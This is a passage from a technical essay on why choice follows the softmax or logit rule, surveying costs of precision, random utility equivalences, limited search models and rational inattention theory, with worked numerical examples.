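The assumption that only the surviving share matters is also doubtful. It fits someone who searches a sorted list by discarding half of it at each step. But someone who eliminates options one at a time needs four steps to get from eight options to four, and only one step to get from two to one, although half the options survive in both cases. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, compare these two kinds of search and conclude that the cost of reducing uncertainty depends on the process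 and the resource.

Gottwald and Braun start from a weaker requirement, that cost must rise whenever probability moves from a less likely option to a more likely one. Costs based on ordinary, Tsallis and Rényi entropy all satisfy it. With KL divergence, dividing a decision into stages also leaves its total cost unchanged. If the cost were Σ p(a)²/q(a) − 1 instead, going straight from four equally likely options to one would cost 3, but settling on a pair and then choosing from it would cost only 1 + 1 = 2. With KL divergence, both routes cost 1.386 nats. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL divergence may therefore represent the part of the cost that no cleverer strategy can avoid. This property of KL divergence resembles Luce's choice axiom, under which making a shortlist first doesn't change the final probabilities. The resemblance is a reason to expect the same formula from both, but a person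 whose costs fall when they divide up a decision would not follow that formula.

### Other costs, other rules

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, allow a wide range of costs. Their chooser maximizes

Σ [u(a)p(a) − c(p(a))],

where c is any strictly convex function whose slope falls to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so every option has some chance. At the optimum,

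c′(p(a)) = u(a) + λ,

where λ is a number shared by all the options on the menu. The softmax rule corresponds to c(p) = (1/β) p log p.

IIA picks out this cost. Under IIA, adding an option multiplies the probabilities of the existing options by a common factor t, while their utilities stay the same. So for any two probabilities p and r,

c′(tp) − c′(tr) = c′(p) − c′(r).

If c is smooth, differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives p c″(p) = r c″(r). This holds for all pairs of probabilities, so p c″(p) is a constant, which we can call 1/β. Integrating twice gives c(p) = (1/β) p log p, plus terms that don't affect choice. Fudenberg and colleagues prove the result for a rich enough collection of menus, without assuming that c is twice differentiable.

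Tsallis entropies can give choice rules without IIA. The Tsallis entropy of order k is (1 − Σ p(a)^k)/(k − 1), which approaches ordinary entropy as k approaches 1. At k = 2, a chooser who maximizes expected utility plus 1 − Σ p(a)², with β = 1, picks A 75% of the time, B 25% of the time and C never. A poor option can drop out because the slope of this cost stays finite at zero probability. In a pair, the probability of the better option is ½ plus a quarter of the utility gap, up to a maximum of 1. This is the truncated linear function on McFadden's list of link functions. The chooser picks C over B a quarter of the time when those are the only options, but never picks C when A is also available. Adding an option worth 1.5 to the menu of A and B raises the odds of A over B from 3 to 7.

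Pitis measured such failures across the Tsallis family. In each simulation, two options had fixed utilities of 1 and 0, and Pitis drew the other options' utilities 500 times from between −3 and 3. The log odds between the two fixed options stayed constant only for ordinary entropy.

Some departures from IIA are plausible. With the cost c(p) = −log p, which John Harsanyi used in 1973, an option worth 1 is chosen 1.62 times as often as a single option worth 0. When there are ten options worth 0, it is chosen only 1.10 times as often as each of them. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that someone with limited cognitive resources might well take more care to distinguish two options when both have a good chance of being chosen. The softmax rule requires people to distinguish the two options equally well however unlikely both are to be chosen. Someone who doubts IIA on these grounds has no reason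 to accept the entropy cost, since the proof assumes IIA.

When there are only two options, almost any link function is possible. The condition for an optimum becomes

c′(p) − c′(1 − p) = u(a) − u(b),

and if c′(p) is half the inverse of the normal curve, the choices follow the normal curve exactly. A cost of precision therefore gives no more support to the logistic for pairwise comparisons than IIA does.

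### Costs and random utility

Nearly every random utility model is equivalent to some cost of precision. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove this for any noise with a positive density and smooth choice probabilities, including correlated noise. Let W be the average of the highest reading, as a function of the utilities. If u(a) rises by a tiny amount, W rises by that amount times the chance that a has the highest reading, so the slope of W in u(a) is the probability of choosing a. Now define the cost of a set of probabilities p as the largest value that

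Σ p(a)u(a) − W(u)

can take over all possible utilities u. Someone who maximizes expected utility minus this cost chooses with exactly the probabilities of the random utility model. For Gumbel noise with a mean of zero, W is (1/β) log Σ exp(βu(b)) and the cost is minus the entropy divided by β.

Normally distributed noise also corresponds to a cost, so being the best response to some cost is weak support for a rule. However, Hofbauer and Sandholm find that among rules that choose each option in proportion to an increasing, differentiable function of its utility, softmax is the only one that can be derived from either random utility or a cost of this kind.

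Not every cost of precision has an equivalent random utility model. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that no random utility model reproduces the logarithmic cost when there are four or more options. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with options worth 3 and −1. Adding an option worth 0 lowers the share of the worst option from 19.1% to 17.7%, and adding another option worth 0 lowers it to 16.1%. The second drop, 1.6 percentage points, is larger than the first, 1.4 points. This can't happen in a random utility model, because some of the choices that would have moved to the second added option have already moved to the first.

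The softmax rule belongs to both groups of models, so choice frequencies can't show which one produced it. But the two accounts imply different values for the same menu. In the working paper that preceded their article, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) point out that their approach adjusts the achieved utility for the number of options, unlike the usual random utility approach. With KL costs, β = 1 and a uniform default, the menu of A and B is worth 1.620 after costs, and adding C lowers this to 1.309. If the noise is a real but hidden part of utility, adding C raises the value from 2.313 to 2.408. A developer deciding whether to show people more options would therefore want to know which account is right.

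### Why would someone who knows the answer randomize?

The main objection is that a chooser who knows the utilities has no evident reason to choose at random. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of its options' utilities, so no mixture can beat the best option. Someone who knows that one button pays $2 and another pays $1 can press the first. A chooser who could calculate exp(βu) for every option would already know enough to pick the best one.

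Costly implementation is a good reply when a task demands skill or speed. It is less convincing when an evaluator has already decided which of two answers is better and only has to click on it.

Another reply is that people randomize on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which a large majority of people gave different answers to the same question asked several times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated. They did so mostly on hard questions, and 29% of the participants paid to flip a coin. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that people deliberately made different choices from two copies of the same menu at the same time, and reported similar behavior among applicants to German universities.

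Fudenberg and colleagues explain such behavior as a hedge. Each option has an unknown bonus, and the chooser fears that an imagined opponent will give the largest bonuses to the options the chooser is least likely to pick. Small bonuses are costly to the opponent and large ones are not, and a particular exponential cost function leads to the softmax rule. On the running menu with β = 1, the bonuses are 0.408 for A, 1.408 for B and 2.408 for C. Every option then has a total value of 2.408, so the chooser is willing to randomize.

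The hedging account drops the assumption that people know their utilities. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants typically said that they randomized because they didn't know which option was best. Their behavior is good evidence that not all inconsistency is accidental error, but it is little evidence of a cost of precision for someone who knows which option is best. It also doesn't test the opponent's exponential cost, and other costs would lead to other choice rules.

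Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that balancing utility against the cost of thinking is itself a decision, usually a harder one than the original. That decision has its own thinking costs, and taking those into account creates yet another decision, without end. The paper concludes that a bounded agent works toward the best option without solving this problem, runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee, and commits to what it has found. The result looks to an observer like a deliberate compromise between utility and cost, but on this view noisy choice is a best response only in the observer's description.

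### Limited search

Ortega and colleagues also describe a search that produces the softmax rule when there are too many options to inspect. The agent draws a candidate at random from the default distribution, looks up its utility, and accepts it with probability

exp(β(u(a) − u\*)),

where u\* is the highest utility attainable. If the agent rejects the candidate, it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting option a is proportional to q(a)exp(βu(a)), so the final choice follows the formula for KL costs exactly.

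On the running menu with β = 1 and a uniform default, the agent always accepts A, accepts B 37% of the time and accepts C 14% of the time. It needs two draws on average and ends up with A 66.5% of the time. This is pointless with three options, because inspecting all of them would guarantee the best. But Ortega and colleagues simulated a search among a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With β = 50, an agent in this setting makes about 100 draws and gets a utility of about 0.98, on average. The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to β and doesn't depend on the number of options, as long as the distribution of utilities stays the same.

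The search explains why choice is noisy, since the agent never learns most of the utilities. It does less to explain the exponential form, which comes from the acceptance rule. Suppose that each draw costs a fixed amount and the agent has just drawn B. Waiting for A takes three draws on average and gains 1, so the agent should keep searching if a draw costs 0.3 and accept B if it costs 0.4. Unless the two options are equally good, it has no reason to accept B 37% of the time. Ortega and colleagues instead make the cost proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Going from 10 draws to 100 then costs as much as going from 100 to 1,000, which is strange for a person who spends the same time on each draw.

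The agent also has to know the highest attainable utility in advance. If it wrongly sets u\* to 1 on the running menu, it accepts A and B whenever it draws them, so it picks each 42% of the time and no longer distinguishes the best option from the second best.

### Comparisons under a deadline

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a process that looks more like human deliberation. Their chooser doesn't know the utilities at the start, and compares options two at a time until a deadline. Roughly, the chooser keeps the winner of each comparison as the current favorite, compares it with another option, and takes whichever option is the favorite when time runs out. Eye-tracking evidence inspired the design, and they report that simulations with physiologically realistic settings support its plausibility.

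If each comparison follows the logistic curve and the chooser is equally likely to compare the favorite with any other option, repeated comparisons lead toward softmax probabilities. At those probabilities, switches from one option to another are as common as switches back. With β = 1, A is the favorite 66.5% of the time and loses 26.9% of its comparisons with B, while B is the favorite 24.5% of the time and loses 73.1% of its comparisons with A. Switches in the two directions are equally common because 0.665 × 0.269 and 0.245 × 0.731 are both about 0.179.

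When the deadline is short, the starting point still has some influence on the choice. If the first favorite is random, the probabilities are 0.537, 0.333 and 0.129 after one comparison and 0.612, 0.286 and 0.102 after two, while the softmax values are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore prove that their process generates the softmax rule approximately.

The logistic curve for each comparison comes from the drift diffusion model, a standard account of binary choice in which the chooser accumulates noisy evidence until it favors one option by a set amount. For example, an evaluator might notice one point at a time, each favoring one of two answers, and stop when either answer is five points ahead. If each point favors the better answer with probability 0.55, independently of the others, the odds that the better answer wins are (0.55/0.45)⁵, or 2.73, a probability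 of 73%. The log odds of the final choice are always five times the log odds of a single point. So if the log odds of a single point are proportional to the utility difference, the choice probability follows the logistic curve.

This argument gives a reason to expect the logistic curve even when there are only two options, where IIA imposes no constraint. But it depends on when the evaluator stops. If they note points for a fixed time and then pick whichever answer is ahead, they are adding up many small, independent pieces of evidence, so their choices roughly follow Thurstone's normal curve instead.

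## Rational inattention and the logit formula

In the cost-of-precision models, the chooser already knows every utility, so it is hard to see why they would ever pick the worse option. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims began to develop in 1998, learning what the options are worth is costly, and people make mistakes because learning everything would cost more than they would gain from it.

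To explain why people react slowly and erratically to economic news that anyone can look up, Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel that, like a telephone line, can carry only a limited flow of information. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, stresses that such a person chooses the nature of their uncertainty as well as its amount. Someone checking a bank account might look closely if the balance is near zero and barely glance at it otherwise. Thurstone had to assume a shape for the noise in people's judgments, but in Sims's theory the shape depends on which mistakes are worth avoiding. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) counts it as an advantage that the theory derives random choice instead of assuming it.

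Most early work on rational inattention dealt with continuous decisions, such as how much to save. In 2015, Matějka and McKay applied the theory to choices from a menu and derived a formula that has softmax as a special case.

### A price for information

Option i has payoff v(i), and v is the whole list of payoffs. The chooser doesn't know v but has a prior, a probability distribution over possible lists. They first decide what to learn by choosing how likely each signal is to appear under each list of payoffs. A signal can be anything that changes their beliefs, such as the impression they get from skimming an answer. They then receive a signal, update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and pick the option with the highest expected payoff.

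The chooser can design any signal, but each nat of mutual information between the signal and the payoffs lowers their utility by λ. At λ = 0, they learn everything and pick the best option. If λ is high enough, they learn nothing and pick whatever looked best beforehand.

Suppose one of two answers is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and λ = 0.5. Finding out for certain which is better removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty and costs 0.347, for a net payoff of 0.653. Learning nothing gives an expected payoff of 0.5. The best plan is to use a signal that favors the better answer 88% of the time, which costs 0.164 and gives an expected net payoff of 0.717.

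Sims's 2003 model gave people a fixed capacity for processing information instead of a price per unit of information. Matějka and McKay note that the same formula holds within any one decision problem, with λ as the marginal value of capacity. But unlike someone with a fixed capacity, a person who faces a price can process more information when the stakes rise. At a given price, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on choice as halving λ, and in the example it raises accuracy from 88% to 98%.

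### Deriving the formula

The first step in the derivation is to show that the chooser needs only one signal per option. Suppose two signals both lead them to pick A. Merging the two would leave their choices and payoffs unchanged but give them less information, which would lower the information cost. Each signal in the best plan therefore corresponds to one recommended option. The chooser always follows the recommendation, so all the randomness in their choice comes from the signal.

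This removes signals from the problem and leaves only P(i|v), the probability of choosing option i when the payoffs are v. The average of P(i|v) over the prior is the default probability P0(i). The chooser now maximizes

E[Σ P(i|v)v(i) − λ Σ P(i|v) log(P(i|v)/P0(i))],

where E averages over the prior and the sums run over the options. The second sum is the KL divergence of the choice probabilities from the defaults, and its average is the mutual information between choice and payoffs. For each list of payoffs, the chooser therefore faces the same kind of cost as someone who knows the utilities and pays to depart from a default. The difference is that the defaults now come from the chooser's own plan.

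The last step is to differentiate. The probabilities for each v must sum to 1, and this constraint gets a multiplier μ(v). Changing P(i|v) also changes P0(i), and the extra term this creates cancels the constant that comes from differentiating p log p. The condition that remains is

v(i) − λ log(P(i|v)/P0(i)) = μ(v).

As in the maximum entropy derivation, requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 then gives

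P(i|v) = P0(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(v(j)/λ).

This is the KL-cost formula with β equal to 1/λ, so a high default probability again works like a fixed bonus to an option's payoff.

Unlike IIA, this argument gives the logistic curve even with only two options. As the payoffs of these fixed options vary, the log odds must be linear in the payoff difference. This linearity comes from the logarithm in mutual information, so a different measure of information would generally produce a different curve.

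### Finding the default probabilities

The formula is incomplete without P0. Averaging both sides over the prior and dividing by P0(i) gives

E[exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(v(j)/λ)] = 1

for every option that the chooser ever picks. For an option they never pick, the left side must be at most 1, since otherwise they would gain by sometimes picking it. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, showed that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

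The defaults usually have no closed formula, as Engh (2026) observes in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, but the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds them easily. It starts from any positive guess, uses the choice formula to calculate the average probability of choosing each option, and takes those averages as the next guess. Suppose the chooser in the example thinks there is an 80% chance that A is the answer worth 1. Starting from one half, the algorithm gives A a default of 0.728, then 0.815, then 0.851, and settles at 0.894.

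With these defaults, the chooser picks A 98% of the time when A is better and 53% of the time when B is better. The defaults have the same effect as adding 1.07 to A's payoff, which is slightly more than the difference in payoff between a good answer and a bad one.

| Prior chance that A is better | Default probability of A | Chance of picking A when A is better | Chance of picking A when B is better |
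|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 88% | 12% |
| 60% | 0.631 | 93% | 19% |
| 70% | 0.763 | 96% | 30% |
| 80% | 0.894 | 98% | 53% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The best plan picks A more often than not even when B is better. With the 80% prior on A, this plan finds the better answer 88% of the time overall at an information cost of 0.068, for a net payoff of 0.813. Always picking A without gathering information would give 0.8. Requiring 88% accuracy both when A is better and when B is better would raise the information cost to 0.110 and reduce the net payoff to 0.771, which is less than always picking A would give.

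The 88% appears again because the chooser stops learning at the same level of confidence whether their prior was 50% or 80%. Whichever answer they pick, they end up 88% sure that it is the better one. Someone who starts out more than 88% sure that A is better would gain too little from more information to justify acquiring it, so they learn nothing and always pick A.

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes an employer who decides in this way whether to hire an applicant. Suppose a good applicant is worth 1 more than leaving the job unfilled and a bad one is worth 1 less. The employer expects 80% of applicants from one group to be good, but 20% from another. With λ = 0.5, the employer hires 98% of the good applicants from the first group and 47% of the equally good applicants from the second.

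The prior doesn't have to be accurate. If A is better only half the time but the chooser is 80% confident in it, they pick the better answer 73% of the time instead of 88%. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a wrong prior is especially harmful in this theory because it also misdirects attention.

### When the formula becomes softmax

If all the default probabilities are equal, they cancel and leave the plain softmax rule. Matějka and McKay proved that this happens when the options are exchangeable in the prior, meaning that swapping the payoffs of any two options leaves the prior unchanged. For example, two wines in unmarked glasses are exchangeable for someone who knows nothing about either.

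The defaults must be equal by symmetry. The options look the same in advance, so if unequal defaults were optimal, swapping them between options would give another optimal plan. But the problem has only one solution as long as the payoffs sometimes differ.

If a prior is exchangeable, its other features don't affect the formula. When the payoff gap is 1 and λ = 0.5, a chooser who expects gaps of about 1 and one who expects gaps of about 3 should both pick the better answer 88% of the time. This prediction is surprisingly strong, because different priors would generally lead to different choices if the two received their information in a fixed form.

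Equal expected payoffs aren't enough to make the default probabilities equal. Suppose B is worth 3 more than A with probability one quarter and 1 less otherwise. The two options have the same expected payoff, but with λ = 0.5 the default probability of B is only 0.29. With two options, the defaults depend only on the payoff difference, so they are equal if each possible gap is equally likely in either direction. This condition is slightly weaker than exchangeability. The hiring example satisfies it if an applicant is as likely to be better than an empty position by any given amount as to be worse by that amount.

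### Why pay by the nat?

Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the cost function. They defend it by imagining a chooser who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which adds the same amount to the cost. Suppose there are four possibilities with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The chooser asks whether the first is true, then the second, then the third, stopping once the answer is known. This takes 1.75 questions on average, which matches the entropy of 1.75 bits (a bit is 0.693 nats). If the four were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits and the chooser would need two questions. Shannon proved that entropy is the lower limit on the average number of questions, and that well-chosen questions can bring the average arbitrarily close to this limit over a long series of problems.

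The long series matters because nobody can ask a fraction of a question about a single pair of answers. When the two answers are equally likely to be better, one question identifies the better one. At λ = 0.5, that question costs 0.347 and raises the expected payoff by 0.5, so the chooser should ask it and will never make a mistake. The plan that is right 88% of the time uses only 0.47 of a question, so it can't be carried out on one pair.

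A chooser can use a fraction of a question per pair only by asking about several pairs at once. With three unrelated pairs, the chooser could ask whether the left answer is better in at least two of them, then pick left for all three if so and right for all three if not. This gets 75% right on average, using a third of a question per pair. The limit implied by mutual information at that rate is 83%, which clever questions about large batches can approach. But people compare answers one pair at a time, so under this argument they have little reason to make the errors that the formula predicts.

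The questions must also cost the same whatever they are about. Sims gives three examples of questions that might each yield one bit: whether a drug works better than existing treatments, which of two packages consumers prefer, and whether it is raining outside. Answering them takes a clinical trial, a focus group and a step outside, which differ enormously in cost. Sims therefore intends the measure for information that is freely available but takes effort to absorb, not for information that requires investigation.

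Ortega and colleagues' objection applies here too, since designing the best plan for learning may be harder than making the original choice. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people need only behave as if they had solved this problem. A recruiter who reads hundreds of CVs a day, for example, learns from experience which parts to look at. The reply works best for repeated decisions, and Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that the theory is less suited to quick decisions in unfamiliar situations.

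### Averages over hidden payoffs

The choice formula holds separately for each list of true payoffs. If a researcher doesn't observe those payoffs, the choice frequencies are averages of the formula over different lists. These averages generally don't follow a softmax rule, and neither do the pooled choices of evaluators with different values of β.

Suppose a researcher knows each person's prior in the example with two answers, but not which answer was better. The frequency of A is then its default probability. Plotted against the difference in expected payoffs, this frequency rises in a straight line from 50% at a difference of 0 to 100% at 0.76. This is the truncated linear link function again, even though every person follows a logistic curve in the true payoffs.

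Measuring only part of the payoffs also distorts the curve. Suppose two options are exchangeable in the chooser's prior, λ = 0.5, and a researcher measures only part of the payoff difference. The unmeasured part is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When the measured part is 1, the true difference is 2 or 0, and the chooser picks the option with the higher measured payoff 74.1% of the time. When the measured part is 2, the true difference is 3 or 1, and the figure rises to 93.9%. A logistic curve fitted to the 74.1% figure would predict only 89.1% in the second case.

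People often know some of the payoffs, such as prices, before they start learning. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) extends the formula to this case. A known advantage affects choice through the payoff and also through the default probabilities, because it changes what the chooser considers worth investigating. A researcher who fits plain softmax would attribute both effects to the payoff.

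Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, applies the theory to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks. Workers see the pay but have to think about the description to judge how hard the task would be for them, and the researcher never observes that difficulty. Wang therefore estimates the distribution of hidden payoffs together with the cost of information. The estimated costs were close to zero when the description specified both the kind and the amount of work. In the fitted model, workers take a task 2.6% of the time on average, which would rise to 8.9% if information costs were halved and to 12.9% if workers had full information. Full information would also weaken their response to pay, with a 1% increase in pay raising the chance of taking a task by only 0.04%, compared with about 0.29% at the estimated costs. A researcher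 who ignored information costs could mistake the stronger response they produce for a greater desire for money.

### Duplicates and similar options

Rational inattention gives a sensible answer to Debreu's bus problem. If the commuter knows in advance that the red and blue buses have the same payoff, their exponentials in the formula are always equal, so only the buses' total default probability affects the expected payoff and the information cost. Matějka and McKay use this to prove that adding a known duplicate does not change the probabilities of choosing the other options, so the commuter still drives 50% of the time. Maćkowiak and colleagues give each bus 25%, but the theory determines only their total, and a commuter who took the red bus 50% of the time and never took the blue one would do just as well.

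The commuter has to know about the duplication beforehand. If all three options look alike in advance and turn out to have equal payoffs, the probability of choosing each is one third, as it would be under IIA.

Options can also be partly similar. Matějka and McKay consider a traveler choosing between two buses and a train. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0, and the train always has a payoff of ½. All three options have the same expected payoff, but their default probabilities depend on the correlation between the buses' speeds. With λ = 0.5, the default probabilities are 25% for each bus and 50% for the train if the correlation is 1, because the buses are then duplicates. If the speeds are independent, the probabilities are 44% for each bus and 12% for the train.

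If the correlation is below about −0.21, the traveler never takes the train. At −0.3, for example, both buses are slow 17.5% of the time, and the train would then be the best choice. But at least one bus is usually fast, so the traveler does better by using all their attention to find out which. The traveler's beliefs, rather than nests chosen by a modeler, determine which options belong together, but a researcher still has to learn those beliefs to predict the choices.

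The train's zero probability also departs from softmax. Caplin and colleagues show that rationally inattentive people typically choose from only part of the menu. The theory therefore allows for options that nobody picks, unlike Luce's original axiom.

### How a new option can help an old one

In a random utility model, adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. If an option has the highest noisy reading on the larger menu, it also has the highest reading on the smaller one. Economists call this property regularity. Matějka and McKay showed that rational inattention can violate it, using three options whose payoffs depend on which of two states the world is in:

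| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | ½ | ½ |
| Gamble | Y | −Y |

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the chooser thinks state 1 has a 75% probability. If only the first two options are available, learning about the state isn't worth the cost. The chooser always picks the safe option, so the long shot has a probability of zero in both states.

When the gamble is added, with Y = 1, a mistake about the state can reduce the chooser's payoff much more, so they learn about the state. If they conclude that state 2 is likely, the long shot is their best choice. They pick it 95% of the time in state 2 and, because their information sometimes misleads them, 5% of the time in state 1. Otherwise they take the gamble, so the safe option's probability falls from 100% to zero.

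Matějka and McKay proved that for any positive λ there are a prior and a value of Y for which adding the new option makes the chooser more likely to pick the long shot in both states. No random utility model can reproduce this, even one with correlated noise. The behavior is reasonable because the new option changes what the chooser knows about the old ones, a change that softmax with fixed utilities cannot represent.

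When the chooser's information is fixed, improving an option can make them less likely to choose it. Suppose the two states are equally likely. Option 1 pays −2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and option 2 pays 0 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. The chooser sees only option 2's payoff plus a random error between −1 and 1. This signal reveals the state, so they pick option 2 in state 1 and option 1 in state 2. If option 2 improves and pays 0 in both states, the signal no longer reveals the state, and the chooser always picks option 1, which pays 1 on average. The improvement therefore reduces the probability of choosing option 2 from one half to zero. Matějka and McKay proved that improving an option never lowers its default probability when the chooser controls what to learn.

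### Two weaker forms of IIA

Matějka and McKay also characterize the formula with two axioms that resemble Luce's. They imagine a researcher who sees what each option yields in each state and how often people choose it, but who doesn't know the payoffs or the prior:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug | pen | nothing |
| 2 | mug | pen | pen |
| 3 | nothing | T-shirt | T-shirt |

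Under the first axiom, if each of two options yields the same thing in one state as in another, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both states, whatever the other options yield. Option 2 yields a pen and option 3 a T-shirt in both state 2 and state 3, so their ratio can't change between those states. Luce's IIA, applied to the items themselves, would also require options 1 and 2 to have the same ratio to option 3 in state 2, since both yield a pen there. The first axiom is weaker and doesn't require this, because people may have favored option 1 before they knew what it would yield.

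The second axiom concerns states in which two options yield the same outcome. If options 1 and 2 both yield a mug in state 1 and both yield a pen in state 2, the ratio of their choice probabilities must be the same in both states. The payoffs cancel, so this ratio equals the ratio of the default probabilities, P0(1)/P0(2).

If people sometimes choose at least three of the options, the two axioms hold exactly when some set of default weights and item values makes the formula fit. As with Luce's weights, these values need not match payoffs measured in some other way. The axioms also don't require the default weights to be the best ones for any particular prior or information cost.

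With only two options, the first axiom imposes no restriction, because fixing both payoffs leaves nothing else to vary. The second applies only when the two payoffs are equal, so it doesn't restrict how choice responds to a difference in value. The case for the logistic curve in pairwise comparisons therefore rests on the cost of information, not on the axioms.

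## Other information costs and laboratory tests of the entropy cost

The logit formula of rational inattention comes from the Shannon cost, which is λ per nat of mutual information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, showed that with other entropy-like costs, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. Costly attention alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the softmax rule.

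The mutual information between choice and payoffs is the entropy of the default probabilities P0 minus the average entropy of the choice probabilities for each list of payoffs v. Fosgerau and colleagues keep this structure but replace entropy with another function, Ω:

information cost = Ω(P0) − E[Ω(P(·|v))].

Every additive random utility model has a corresponding Ω, equal to minus the cost function that Hofbauer and Sandholm derive from the model's noise. Gumbel noise gives ordinary entropy and the logit formula. With any other noise, the inattentive person chooses as if they added that noise to v(i) + s(i), where s(i) is a bonus that depends only on the default probabilities. If two answers look alike in advance, their bonuses are equal and cancel. An evaluator whose Ω comes from normal noise would then follow Thurstone's normal curve exactly, and would be just as rationally inattentive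 as one who follows the logistic curve.

The equivalence holds for one prior at a time. A different prior changes the default probabilities, which changes the bonuses, so a random utility model with fixed utilities no longer fits. This is why adding a new option can make an old one more popular under rational inattention but not under random utility.

Fosgerau and colleagues work through the cost that leads to nested logit. When all nests share the same parameter ζ, between 0 and 1, it simplifies to

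cost = I(nest) + ζ × I(option within the nest),

where the first term is the information that the choice carries about the payoffs through its nest alone, and the second is what the exact option adds. At ζ = 1 the sum is ordinary mutual information. They simulate five options with independent values between 0 and 1, three in one nest and two in another. Under the Shannon cost, the person picks each option 20% of the time on average and finds the best one 28% of the time. With ζ = 0.5, the person picks each option in the larger nest 22% of the time and each in the smaller nest 17%, and finds the best one 35% of the time. Fosgerau and colleagues attribute the difference to spillovers, as when a shopper who inspects one vegetable learns how fresh the others are. But setting ζ to 0.5 also halves the price of telling options in a nest apart, so some improvement is unsurprising.

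In *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, Hébert and Woodford study a person who gathers evidence continuously and decides when to stop. In a broad class of cases, this person's choices match those of someone who faces a suitable one-off information cost. That cost can be mutual information (the Shannon cost), but gradual learning can also lead to other costs.

### When only payoffs matter

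What sets the Shannon cost apart is that it ignores everything about a situation except the payoffs. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, made this precise. They start from costs of the form

cost = E[T(belief after learning)] − T(belief before learning),

where T is a strictly convex function of the probabilities that a person assigns to the possible states of the world. The Shannon cost uses minus λ times the entropy for T.

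They then add a condition called invariance under compression. Suppose that every available option pays the same in state 1 as in state 2. Merging the two states into one, or splitting one state into several, would not change how likely each combination of payoffs is. The condition requires that behavior not change either. If T is the same function for every prior, only the Shannon cost satisfies the condition.

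Suppose a screen shows 100 dots, each red or blue, and the number of red dots is equally likely to be 10, 49, 51 or 90. A person earns 1 for correctly naming the more common color. Red is the correct answer in two of the four states and blue in the other two, so under the Shannon cost the person behaves as if there were only two states. With λ = 0.5, they are right 88% of the time whether the split is 90 to 10 or 51 to 49.

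Under the Shannon cost, being more accurate on the easy 90–10 screens than on the hard ones wastes attention, although almost anyone would expect better results on the easy screens. Being right 99% of the time on the easy screens and 77% on the hard ones would give the same overall accuracy as being equally accurate on both, but would cost 0.198 instead of 0.164. The cost is higher because a person's answers carry more information in total when accuracy is uneven, and mutual information counts that information regardless of how easy it was to see.

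Caplin, Dean and Leahy regard the condition as an ideal of efficiency, since the person learns nothing about distinctions that don't affect payoffs. The condition is plausible if the screen shows the number of red dots as a numeral, because reading "51" is no harder than reading "90". It is much less plausible if the screen shows the dots themselves. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) describes several economists' objection that similar outcomes should be harder to tell apart, and that an information cost without this property can give substantially different predictions.

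### Three alternative costs

Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, build similarity into the cost. They group states into overlapping neighborhoods and charge for the information that a signal gives about the state within each one:

cost = Σ κ(k) × μ(k) × I(k).

The sum runs over the neighborhoods, κ(k) is the unit cost of information in neighborhood k, μ(k) is the probability that the true state is in k, and I(k) is the mutual information between signal and state given that the state is in k. The modeler has to decide which states are neighbors, but adjacent states are an obvious choice when the states have a natural order.

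For example, suppose there are 49, 50, 51 or 52 red dots, all equally likely, and the person earns 1 for saying correctly whether there are more than 50. All four states form one neighborhood and each adjacent pair forms another, with a cost parameter of 0.4 for every neighborhood. The person is then right 80% of the time when there are 50 or 51 red dots, and 89% when there are 49 or 52. Accuracy rises gradually with distance from the threshold because 50 and 51 form a neighborhood of their own, which adds to the information cost of a signal that changes abruptly between them. With only two states, the neighborhood cost is a Shannon cost, and accuracy again follows a logistic curve in the reward.

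Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz object to a different feature of mutual information in *The Cost of Information* (2018). Suppose a person can toss a coin that matches the true state 80% of the time. The Shannon cost of one toss is 0.19λ, and the cost of certainty is 0.69λ, less than four times as much. That seems far too low if the person has to produce the information by running trials or taking measurements, although Sims meant the cost to apply to processing information that is already available.

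They require instead that two independent observations cost exactly as much as the two would cost separately. The result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost,

cost = Σ b(i, j) × KL(signals in state i, signals in state j),

where the sum runs over ordered pairs of different states and b(i, j) is the price of distinguishing state i from state j. A modeler can set higher prices for pairs that look alike. Certainty is now infinitely expensive. If there are two equally likely states and a correct answer earns r, the log odds x of being right satisfy

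x + (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 = r/(4b),

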